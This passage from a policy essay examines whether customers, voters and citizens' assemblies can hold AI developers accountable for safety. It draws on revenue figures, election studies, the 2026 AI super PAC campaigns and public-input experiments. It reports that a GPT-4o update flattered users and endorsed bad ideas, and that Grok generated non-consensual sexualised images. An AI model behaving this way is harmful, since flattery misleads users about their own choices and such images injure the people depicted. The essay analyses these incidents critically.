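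Customers may still have punished OpenAI in a way that doesn't show up in the totals. Suppose the incident cost OpenAI $500 million in sales that quarter. Without the incident, revenue would have grown by about 57% instead of 50%, and nobody outside the company could tell the difference. A loss of that size would be more than enough to deter the developer in the earlier example, who saved $200 million a year by skimping on safety. But rapid growth would make the loss even harder for managers to notice than the cost of a car recall. Businesses with annual contracts may also not have been able to leave yet.

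Customers don't appear to have moved to Anthropic in large numbers either. Its revenue growth slowed to about 47% in the same quarter, from more than 140% the quarter before, though the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, attributes the slowdown mainly to model quality. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by Astra. He also cites problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, but not safety.

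The break-in doesn't seem to have damaged the industry's reputation among app users. Apptopia estimates that the number of Americans using chatbot apps each day fell by 3.4% in August, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was merging with another app. But that was the third monthly fall in a row, so the decline began before the break-in.

### When users prefer the riskier product

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it so agreeable that it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour slightly off, but it went ahead after the small number of users who tried the model liked it. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

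The developer's close attention to its customers was part of the problem in this case. An answer that pleases someone now may harm her later, if it encourages her to stop taking medicine or to trust a delusion, but ratings given on the spot measure only whether it pleased her. Customers also helped correct the mistake, because many of them complained publicly once the flattery became obvious. They could do so because anyone could see the fault in an everyday conversation.

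Some users were nevertheless deeply attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, they protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports that OpenAI later retired the model, citing product consolidation and better customisation.

Many of the protesting customers missed a familiar personality, and a model can be warm without agreeing to everything, so the protest doesn't prove that they wanted a dangerous model. But a developer deciding whether to withdraw a risky model would learn from the episode that it can lose some of its most loyal customers by doing so.

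Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years, some on specialised services such as Replika and others on ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. Participants described harms such as unsolicited sexual content, and risks such as emotional dependency. They generally knew about the risks but kept using the companions, trying to limit their use and resigning themselves to the loss of privacy. Some felt stigmatised by safety features. Participants nevertheless wanted regulation, though not a ban.

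Leaving is unusually hard for such users because they lose a relationship they have spent months or years shaping. Eom and colleagues argue that companion companies in effect sell continuity, so a user's dependence brings in the revenue. Telling these customers about a risk may therefore change their behaviour very little. The interviews can't establish how common this is, because Eom and colleagues recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, where people who had noticed a risk and quietly quit would be hard to find.

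Grok's case differs because its users could enjoy a feature that harmed other people. In January 2026, xAI faced a scandal because Grok had created sexualised images of real people without their consent. The app's share of daily use in the United States rose that month from 12% to 15.2%, its highest yet, according to Apptopia's February brief.

The scandal didn't necessarily cause the rise. Fortune (2026) reports that Grok's share had been only 1.6% a year earlier, so it was already growing quickly. News coverage may also have made people curious. Apptopia's figures cover the separate Grok app, so they would miss anyone who stopped using Grok inside the social network X. Still, they show no sign that American users punished the company at the time.

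Grok did lose users later. Its share fell to 13.5% in March, and its daily US users fell by 28.2% between April and early July. A boycott over images would more likely have started in January or February, when Grok was still gaining daily users, though the later losses may be a delayed punishment. Apptopia's July brief suggests that casual users were the ones leaving, and finds that a growing share of those who stayed also use Claude and ChatGPT. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, downloads rose by 16.6% and daily users by 1.9%, so a better product seems to have affected Grok's popularity more quickly than the scandal did.

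### What people would pay for safety

None of these events shows how much customers would pay for safety. ChatGPT and Claude both have free versions, so people could switch in protest without paying. A few did pay, since Lee estimates that subscription revenue from Claude's US app rose by 28% and 25% on the two days around the Pentagon announcement. But they also got a product that many reviewers and programmers already liked.

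Claude's higher prices are also not good evidence that customers pay extra for safety. Mint reports that Claude's cheapest paid plan costs $20 a month and ChatGPT's costs $8, and that 13% of Claude's iPhone users subscribe, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, but Shah offers a simpler explanation, that Claude attracts people who use AI for work and can earn back the price of a subscription.

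Surveys suggest much more concern about AI than customers' behaviour does. Apptopia's September brief cites a Pew finding that 52% of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, and a Gallup finding that 71% oppose a data centre in their area. Yet Apptopia's May brief reports that the share of Americans in its data who had never used an AI app fell from 42.3% to 40.3% between December 2025 and April 2026. Half of the occasional users gave up AI in a given month, but almost none of the heaviest users did.

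People may sincerely worry about AI and still use it. Adam Blacker, who writes the briefs, suggests that some may agree with the critics but fear falling behind without AI. One person can barely reduce her own risk by giving up AI, so her use of it is weak evidence of how much she would want the whole industry to spend on safety. The surveys can overstate concern, because people can express it without giving anything up.

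A choice experiment could measure the value of safety more directly. Researchers would ask people to choose between two equally capable assistants, one at $20 a month and the other at $25 with independently checked safeguards. If half chose each, the typical participant would value the checked safeguards at about $5 a month. It would be especially useful to vary who benefits from the safeguards, because if participants also paid to protect strangers, a trusted safety label could have a much larger effect than it would on the self-interested users in the earlier example.

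Unless people had to spend their own money, even this would measure only what they say they would pay. People commonly overstate in surveys what they would pay for a public benefit, which economists call hypothetical bias. A stronger test would be to sell both versions to real subscribers, charge more for the safer one, and count how many still paid for it after a few months.

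## Can voters do what customers cannot?

Elections avoid two problems that weaken customers' influence over AI developers. People who never bought a product can still vote on how the government treats its maker, and the politicians who win can set binding rules for every developer in the country at once.

In the earlier example, the 100 million users of an AI service wouldn't pay $10 each for a safeguard, because it would save each of them only $1 while saving other people $49 per user. Suppose those other people are 150 million adults in the same country who don't use the service. A law requiring the safeguard would cost each user a net $9 and save each of the others about $33. It would win 60% of the vote even if everybody voted selfishly.

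Voting also makes it cheaper to be unselfish. A customer who chooses the safer service pays the extra $10 whatever other people do, while a voter who supports the law pays only if it passes, and then all the other users pay too. Similarly, a developer doesn't fall behind its rivals by obeying a rule that also applies to them, which is why the labs in Gan's model are so much safer under a common rule.

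But if the 150 million people lived abroad, they would have no vote and the users would reject the law. Children and future generations have no vote either. Because a single vote almost never decides a national election, a voter gains very little by studying AI policy.

### Punishing and choosing

Political scientists have two main accounts of how elections influence politicians. In the sanction model, voters punish bad conduct by removing the incumbent, and fear of losing office keeps politicians diligent. The economist Robert Barro set out the idea in *The Control of Politicians* (1973), and the political scientist John Ferejohn developed it in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986). In Ferejohn's model, politicians are all alike, and voters see results but not effort, so they can't tell laziness from bad luck. The best they can do is set a standard and re-elect any incumbent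 who meets it. Incumbents do little if the standard is too low, but if it is too high, unlucky incumbents stop trying because they expect to lose anyway.

An incumbent in this model makes an effort if

value of staying in office × gain in the chance of re-election > cost of the effort.

That gain is small when the effort goes into preventing a rare disaster. Suppose a lax AI policy leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year and a strict one leaves 0.1%, and voters remove any government that presides over a disaster. Over a four-year term, the chance of disaster is about 3.9% under the lax policy and 0.4% under the strict one, so the strict policy lowers the government's chance of being removed over a disaster by only 3.5 percentage points. A government that would lose more than that by annoying donors or slowing economic growth will choose the lax policy. Voters could give it a much stronger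 incentive by judging the policy itself instead of waiting for a disaster, but they would need to know which policies work.

In the selection model, voters use elections mainly to pick people they expect to act well. James Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) showed that this can undermine the threat of punishment. By election day the last term is over, so a sensible voter cares about the next one. She loses nothing by punishing the incumbent for a poor record if the challenger looks equally good. But if either candidate looks even slightly better, she will vote for that one, and past conduct matters only as evidence of what each candidate is like.

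Electing politicians who already care about safety has an advantage over threatening to vote them out when they can't run again. A president in a final term has no re-election to lose, much as a firm making its last sale has no future sales to lose by being dishonest. Voters can punish the president's party, but that may not worry the president much. A president who cared about safety before winning office should still care in the final term.

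For selection to work, voters have to recognise candidates who would really put AI safety first, and promises don't help much. Suppose half of all candidates would do so. If 90% of them promise to, and 60% of the others make the same promise, a candidate who makes it is 60% likely to be sincere. A record of acting on safety despite industry opposition is better evidence. If 20% of the sincere candidates and 2% of the others have written a safety law that the industry fought, a candidate who has written one is about 91% likely to be sincere.

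In early 2026, American voters who wanted safer AI would have had to study individual candidates, because party labels gave them little guidance. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. On AI, 20% preferred the Republicans and 19% the Democrats, while 33% said neither party was doing a good job and 24% thought the two were about the same.

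### What elections are good for

The political scientist Adam Przeworski defended Schumpeter's minimal idea of democracy without claiming that elections produce good policy. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy: A Defense* (1999), he argued that elections let people change their government without bloodshed. A party that loses can expect to win another time, so it has a reason to wait instead of fighting. This would be true to some extent even if a coin toss decided who governed. With a vote, the losers can also see from the count how many people they would be up against if they rebelled.

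This is a strong argument for holding elections, but it doesn't show that they lead to safer AI. The argument also depends on defeat being temporary. People who believed that one government's AI policy could do permanent damage would have less reason to wait for the next election.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that voters can even punish the right governments. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that voters blame incumbents for misfortunes that no government controls. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, which they say reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the beach towns. They also find that voters judge a government's economic record mainly by the period just before an election.

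Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall challenged the first claim in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They examined fatal shark attacks over more than a century of US elections and found little evidence that the attacks hurt incumbents. But the broader criticism doesn't depend on the shark evidence. If voters do punish bad luck, a government could lose office over an AI disaster it had done everything reasonable to prevent, while another could neglect the danger for years and win again because no disaster had happened yet.

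### Do voters reward prevention?

Natural disasters provide a better test, because governments don't cause hurricanes but do decide how to prepare for them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in each county with that county's results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and counted spending in the three years before each election. The analysis controlled for permanent differences between counties and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

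Voters rewarded disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for each $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. (On Healy and Malhotra's scale, the coefficients were 0.454 for relief, with a standard error of 0.133, and −0.136 for preparedness, with a standard error of 0.104.) The damage itself cost the president's party few votes, if any.

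Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, about sixteen times as much.

They also looked into why voters behaved this way. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no more votes than longer ones, so a later president getting the credit was probably not the reason. The form of the spending seemed to matter more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for a whole community, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. This is discouraging for AI safety, which gives everyone a little protection but involves no direct payments to voters.

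But the study can't show that voters disliked preparedness. Apart from grants for firefighters, the government spent between $0.53 and $1.59 a person on preparedness in the three years before each election, and few people could have noticed sums that small. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters would have rewarded the spending if they had heard about it.

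Politicians might underinvest in prevention even if voters understood its benefits perfectly. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a model in which only politicians know their own motives. In the model, fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates. Other researchers connect this model with a fear that governments will waste or steal money meant for prevention.

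A simplified example, not taken from Gailmard and Patty, shows how that fear could work. Suppose 70% of politicians are honest. An honest politician proposes a big prevention programme only when the country needs it, which is 30% of the time. A corrupt one proposes it 90% of the time, because nobody can easily check what the money achieved. A politician who proposes a big programme is therefore only 44% likely to be honest, compared with 94% for one who doesn't. Voters do better by replacing the proposer with an unknown challenger, who is 70% likely to be honest. Honest politicians who foresee this will propose fewer programmes, which makes the remaining proposals even more suspicious.

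Voters could be similarly suspicious of strict AI rules. A costly licensing scheme might protect the public, or it might protect established developers from new competitors, and voters would find it hard to tell which. They would have particular reason to be suspicious if a large developer had helped pay for the campaign.

The most direct reply to Healy and Malhotra is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024). Of 2,932 American adults surveyed in 2021, 69% said the government should put prevention before relief, while 20% preferred the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The preference held when respondents were given a list of arguments for relief, and a second survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, gave similar results.

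Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had declined to do so. Spending more on prevention increased support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who said they would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

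People may accept a hypothetical tax more readily than a real one, so Gilens and colleagues also checked real votes. From 1990 to 2022, state legislatures put eleven measures devoted to disaster prevention on general election ballots. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on ballots over a similar period. Texans, for example, approved $800 million for flood works. But with only eleven measures, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. The survey participants were also not a random sample of Americans, although the researchers weighted the results to correct for this.

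The two studies are compatible if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. The voters Healy and Malhotra studied had to notice the spending themselves, whereas a survey question or ballot paper describes it to them. A further study, summarised in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), also suggests that information matters. People who opposed preparedness tended to know little about its advantages over relief, and living through a disaster made no clear difference. Politicians may be misinformed too. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

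This is more hopeful for AI safety than Healy and Malhotra's result alone. Voters may reward a politician who prevents harm if someone tells them about it in a form they can judge, for example during an election campaign.

### The campaign of 2026

Two groups of political committees spent heavily to influence AI policy before the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Both relied on super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wanted light national rules that would override state laws. Public First started a few months later and supported stricter oversight.

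| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending on the elections | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a much lower combined total of $79 million from the tracker Tech Influence Watch. The tracker covers 68 House and Senate seats and may count different kinds of spending.

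The win rates don't show which policy voters preferred. Leading the Future spent much of its money supporting candidates in safe seats, including some with hardly any record on AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which earns goodwill and makes a group look powerful. The side that AI and cryptocurrency groups favoured lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. White's count combines the two industries, and most of the money on the losing side came from cryptocurrency, so it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of AI money.

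Much of the advertising told voters little about AI, so the voters it persuaded helped to choose an AI policy without knowing it. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to discuss subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant never mentioning AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an early ad supporting Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. The ad called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned American technology investment and the race with China, but did not refer to AI directly.

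Donors had trouble choosing politicians too. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids", NDTV Profit reports. Ordinary voters can hardly expect to judge politicians better than donors who spend millions on choosing them.

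### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive contest over AI was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. A record like that is hard to build, so it ought to help voters select someone serious about safety. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost.

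Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Bores, who wrote a safety law, blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat. But Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf, nearly twice as much as his opponents spent against him. These totals give no reason to think that money alone beat him, though the attacks may have hurt him more than the support helped. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of safety when it rejected Bores.

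Other politicians thinking of sponsoring a similar law can now expect millions of dollars of advertising against them, and possibly even more supporting them. Cautious politicians might avoid the subject, which would weaken the influence of voters who want new rules.

Leading the Future also lost financial support over its part in the race. Brockman had already given the group $25 million, and he withdrew a second gift of the same size after what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Unlike voters, a company's staff can put pressure on its leaders before election day.

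The AI groups then largely avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed election filings shortly before the November vote and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. If so, public opinion changed how openly the industry campaigned, but it may not have changed what the industry asked politicians for in private.

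### Was it a vote for AI safety?

The Democrats won the House and the Senate, and several candidates with records on AI regulation did well. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each led the way on major state AI laws, won House seats. Rutinel, who defeated a sitting Republican, made his support for such laws central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

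In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. About six in ten said the same in the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 voters. But only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote (Boston 25 News, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*, 2026). More than half said the same of government corruption, and slightly fewer of the cost of living (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026).

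Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) shows that NBC's question about the country's most important problem offered six answers, and AI wasn't one of them, so the results don't show where AI ranked. The economy came first with 39% and the state of democracy second with 33%.

CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Prices were rising faster than when he took office, and most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy. This fits the sanction model well, because voters punished the governing party for price rises they could see on their grocery receipts. The election doesn't show that they would punish a party for lax oversight of AI, which leaves no such evidence until something goes wrong.

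The South Carolina Senate race shows how hard it is to separate the effect of AI from the national swing. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, but she lost in a state that Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have helped Andrews, but Republicans also lost in places where AI was a smaller issue.

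Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost their races, according to a tally of the closest contests that Stan cites. In Alabama, for instance, Public First spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques through his primary, but he lost the general election. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI policy, the Republicans Public First supported should have done noticeably better than the others. These results show no such difference, though there are too few races to rule out a small one.

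Candidates had also made AI data centres an issue, and Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some measures banned data centres outright, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules.

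People may vote against a data centre because they worry about electricity bills, water and land, not because the models inside it are dangerous. Building it elsewhere solves their problem without making any model safer, and the Cato Institute notes that Google announced a $15 billion data-centre expansion in Malaysia. Still, the two concerns overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre in their community.

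The same exit poll is some of the best evidence that opinions about AI decided few votes. Most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. They had to accept or reject a party's whole programme, and other parts of it mattered more to them.

NBC's pollsters found in March that worries about jobs were a major reason for hostility to AI, especially among young people and women under 50. A voter who fears losing her job might want to slow AI down, which could also reduce the risk of disaster. But she might be just as satisfied with retraining or unemployment pay, which would do nothing to reduce that risk.

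A better test would isolate the effect of safety policy. Researchers could show voters pairs of candidates from the same party who differ in whether they would require safety tests, and vary what each says about jobs and data centres. Primaries come closer to this than general elections because all the candidates belong to one party. But the leading candidates in the most prominent AI primary both supported safety, so that race is a poor test.

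### An industry on both sides

Voters who disliked the AI industry's influence could not escape it by choosing the other side. OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against strict regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped pay for the campaign in favour of it. Scripps News reports that Public First Action, part of the Public First network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Amodei gave $1 million himself. Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not go towards elections, but a donation that covers an organisation's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigning.

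The public benefits in some ways from having companies on both sides. A developer that wants stricter rules knows the technology well and can pay to inform voters about dangers that its rivals would rather not discuss. Without Public First, politicians who supported regulation would have had much less help against Leading the Future's money. This is a political version of the competition that Schumpeter described, in which the public gets useful information as a by-product of rivals' efforts to win.

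But the rivals may agree on things that many voters would question. NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI" that rely largely on technology money. They disagreed about how government should oversee frontier models, but neither campaigned for developers to stop building them. Voters who wanted a halt, or who cared mostly about jobs, had no comparably rich organisation representing them. A law that both companies could accept might also leave out precautions expensive for both.

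Smaller independent groups also took part. White reports that the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against one Republican in North Carolina, about 1% of what either of the two large networks spent.

### From votes to rules

The winners of November's congressional races take their seats in January 2027, so the new members have not yet voted on any AI law. The only direct changes came from the local ballot measures on data centres, which restrict where companies can build but don't regulate how they train, test or release a model.

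Even after January, a minority can block new federal rules that most voters want. A bill has to pass the House and normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome delaying tactics. Trump can then veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. He has resisted stronger federal oversight of AI, and his term lasts until January 2029.

Those obstacles also hinder Leading the Future, which wants a single national rulebook that Congress would have to pass. Deadlock in Congress therefore leaves existing state laws in force as well as blocking new federal ones.

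The vote may have an effect before any law passes. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told Bloomberg (in a story carried by NDTV Profit) that members of Congress would now fear opposing voters more than they feared the industry's money. He has an interest in saying so, but politicians do respond to expected punishment, just as the head teachers in Bovens's example responded to the possibility that parents would move their children, even though parents rarely did.

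A party that controls Congress can also use committees to summon executives and demand documents without the president's agreement. Senator Ed Markey joked to Politico that technology companies would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Hearings could allow Congress to question developers, which Bovens considers necessary for accountability and customers can rarely do, but hearings alone cannot make a developer install a safeguard.

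A more basic difficulty is that major models can come out more often than elections are held. Americans elect the House every two years, the president every four and each senator every six. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, in September 2026. At that pace, voters who disapprove of how Congress handles Astra will probably see another major model before they can vote again in November 2028. Gan's scenario assumes an 18-month race, which could start and finish between two congressional elections.

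Legislators, however, can pass one rule that covers all later models, or give an agency the power to act between elections. Voters' influence then depends on whether the legislature has done this before a dangerous model arrives, because voters must wait until the next election to remove legislators who failed to act.

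## What would a public say in the decisions add?

Many Americans want more influence over AI than an election gives them. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. The same voters ranked AI last on a list of 13 issues, so many of them might not spend much time taking part in those decisions. The pollsters were also working for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched after losing his primary, and he has an interest in the result.

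Participation lets members of the public help make a decision, rather than only choose who makes it. For example, a participant might help decide which tests a developer must run.

The best-known method is the citizens' assembly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) explains how this kind of process works. The organisers set a question and define the population on whose behalf a group will answer it. They usually draw the group's members from that population by lot (sortition) and try to make the group resemble the whole population. Members learn about the question, discuss it and reach a decision.

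A member of an assembly has a much better reason to study the question than a voter does, because one vote in 100 may well affect the outcome. Nobody campaigns for a seat, so super PACs have no race to spend money on. But if organisers choose 100 people at random, a minority making up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having no member. With 1,000 people that chance is close to zero, but the group is too large to hold a single conversation.

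### What the companies tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to help write a constitution for Claude, meaning a list of principles the company uses to train the model. They called the project Collective Constitutional AI and recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population. Participants voted online on proposed principles and could add their own for others to vote on, but they did not meet to discuss them. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on the result. It reported that the public's list overlapped with its own by about half, and that the new model showed less social bias and was about as capable. According to Ovadya and colleagues, only one clause from the project went into training a model that Anthropic released.

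OpenAI began the same year with its "democratic inputs" programme, which gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to build prototypes of a democratic process for setting rules for AI. The company suggested questions such as when an AI system should criticise public figures and how it should present disputed views. It said the experiments were not binding, at least for now.

OpenAI then consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed examples of model behaviour and proposed rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that the studies were not yet representative but had led to some changes. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. It found that people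 largely agreed with the Spec, and it adopted some changes where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80%. This is reassuring about the rules OpenAI asked about, but it can't show what people thought of decisions the survey left out.

Meta's Community Forums involved more discussion. For its 2023 forum on generative AI, Meta worked with researchers at Stanford University and recruited 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They read briefing material, talked in small online groups and asked experts questions. The researchers polled them before and after to see how discussion had changed their minds. The poll questions were about chatbots, such as how far a chatbot should behave like a human. Meta treated the answers as advice for its policies and products.

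### How much power the companies gave up

Ovadya and colleagues grade such schemes on the Democracy Levels, a scale of how much of a decision a company or government has handed over. They modeled it on the scale for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the release of a new model.

| Level | What the public body does | Example: releasing a model |
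|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Advises when asked | An assembly recommends a safety standard, and the company uses it as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a decision that applies by default | The company must adopt the standard unless it vetoes or amends it under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company has no veto, unless the standard is illegal or impossible to meet |
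| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition arises | The assembly meets automatically when a model reaches a certain capability |
| 5 | Also controls the process | Public bodies that check one another decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues put both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by announcing in advance how it would edit the public's principles and the grounds on which it would reject them, and level 3 by promising to adopt them. By these definitions, OpenAI's schemes also belong at level 1 or below, because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

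Companies can hand over more than this. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that rules on whether particular posts should stay on Meta's social networks, makes binding decisions, which Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4. But the board's members are not a representative sample of any group, a ruling on one post has very little effect on Meta, and the board's recommendations on wider policy are only advice.

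A higher level isn't always better, because a binding decision from an ill-informed or unrepresentative group could be worse than none. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also propose grading the quality of the process, the company's ability to bind itself and the public's trust in the result. Some of them have professional ties to the subject, as two worked at Meta's AI laboratory and another at Remesh, whose software supports large group discussions.

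### The questions they left out

These experiments consulted the public only on how a model should behave once people were using it, which is part of choosing safeguards for release. They did not cover whether to train or release a model, nor did they cover the training run itself, testing, the company's internal use of a model or its withdrawal.

The political scientist Henry Farrell noticed this gap in OpenAI's call for democratic inputs. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he writes that the company wanted help with questions that AI developers find a nuisance, and avoided those central to its profits, such as who decides on new releases and who gets the money. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with people who work in AI, which suggest that commercial developers mostly ask the public for quick input on narrow questions and seldom let it help define the problem.

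Yet release is among the decisions that most need public involvement, by the criteria Ovadya and colleagues suggest. They see a stronger moral case for handing a decision to the public if it affects third parties, if those people can't reasonably avoid the effects, and if the stakes justify the cost of consulting them. Releasing a dangerous model meets all three criteria. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, and large changes to models that users depend on emotionally. An assembly might have weighed the loss of GPT-4o against the model's dangers more fairly than OpenAI could while its most devoted customers were protesting.

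Governments can restrict the agenda too. In autumn 2025 Canada gave the public 30 days to comment on its national AI strategy. Only three of the consultation's 26 questions were about safety and public trust, according to CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026), and most of the others were about research, adoption and the growth of the industry. More than 160 organisations and individuals signed a letter rejecting the process. Some of the critics opened their own "people's consultation", in which anyone could raise any subject, though the government had no obligation to read the answers.

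Proposals from 2026 would give the public more power. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would select three model constitutions from candidates put forward by developers, by researchers or through large public petitions. A developer could ignore all three, but would then lose access to federal contracts that required one.

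This would back the public's choice with money, although the choice would still be about behaviour. The government would also have to accept limits on what it could buy. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic in February 2026 for insisting on two restrictions, so it might well resist a council that could impose more.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a global citizens' assembly, independent of developers and governments, to help set the pace (Landemore, 2026). They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which every hunter prefers to share a stag but will settle for a hare if he expects the others to give up. If the comparison is right, developers and governments need a way to check on one another and a witness they all trust, but they don't need a world authority to force them to slow down.

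The comparison holds only under some conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain a slower pace only if the shared risk is high enough. Below that level, they would race even if each could reassure the other. An assembly would also have no inspectors of its own, so it could say what pace people wanted, but others would have to check whether developers kept to it.

### Authority and knowledge

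Advocates expect public participation to give safety decisions an authority that company boards lack. OpenAI's board, whose job was to put humanity's interests before profit, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but took him back within days. Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, argue that the board gave way partly because people did not accept its authority to issue binding orders. Four people had decided to dismiss Altman and explained the decision only vaguely. Landemore and Tasioulas want decision-makers to give reasons to staff and the public, and they favour citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies to account.

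The board's main problem after it dismissed Altman was probably staff opposition, not a lack of legitimacy. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. An assembly's approval would not have obliged any of them to keep working there. It might have made the decision harder to write off as the whim of four people, but no company has tested whether a decision with a public mandate can survive opposition from that many staff.

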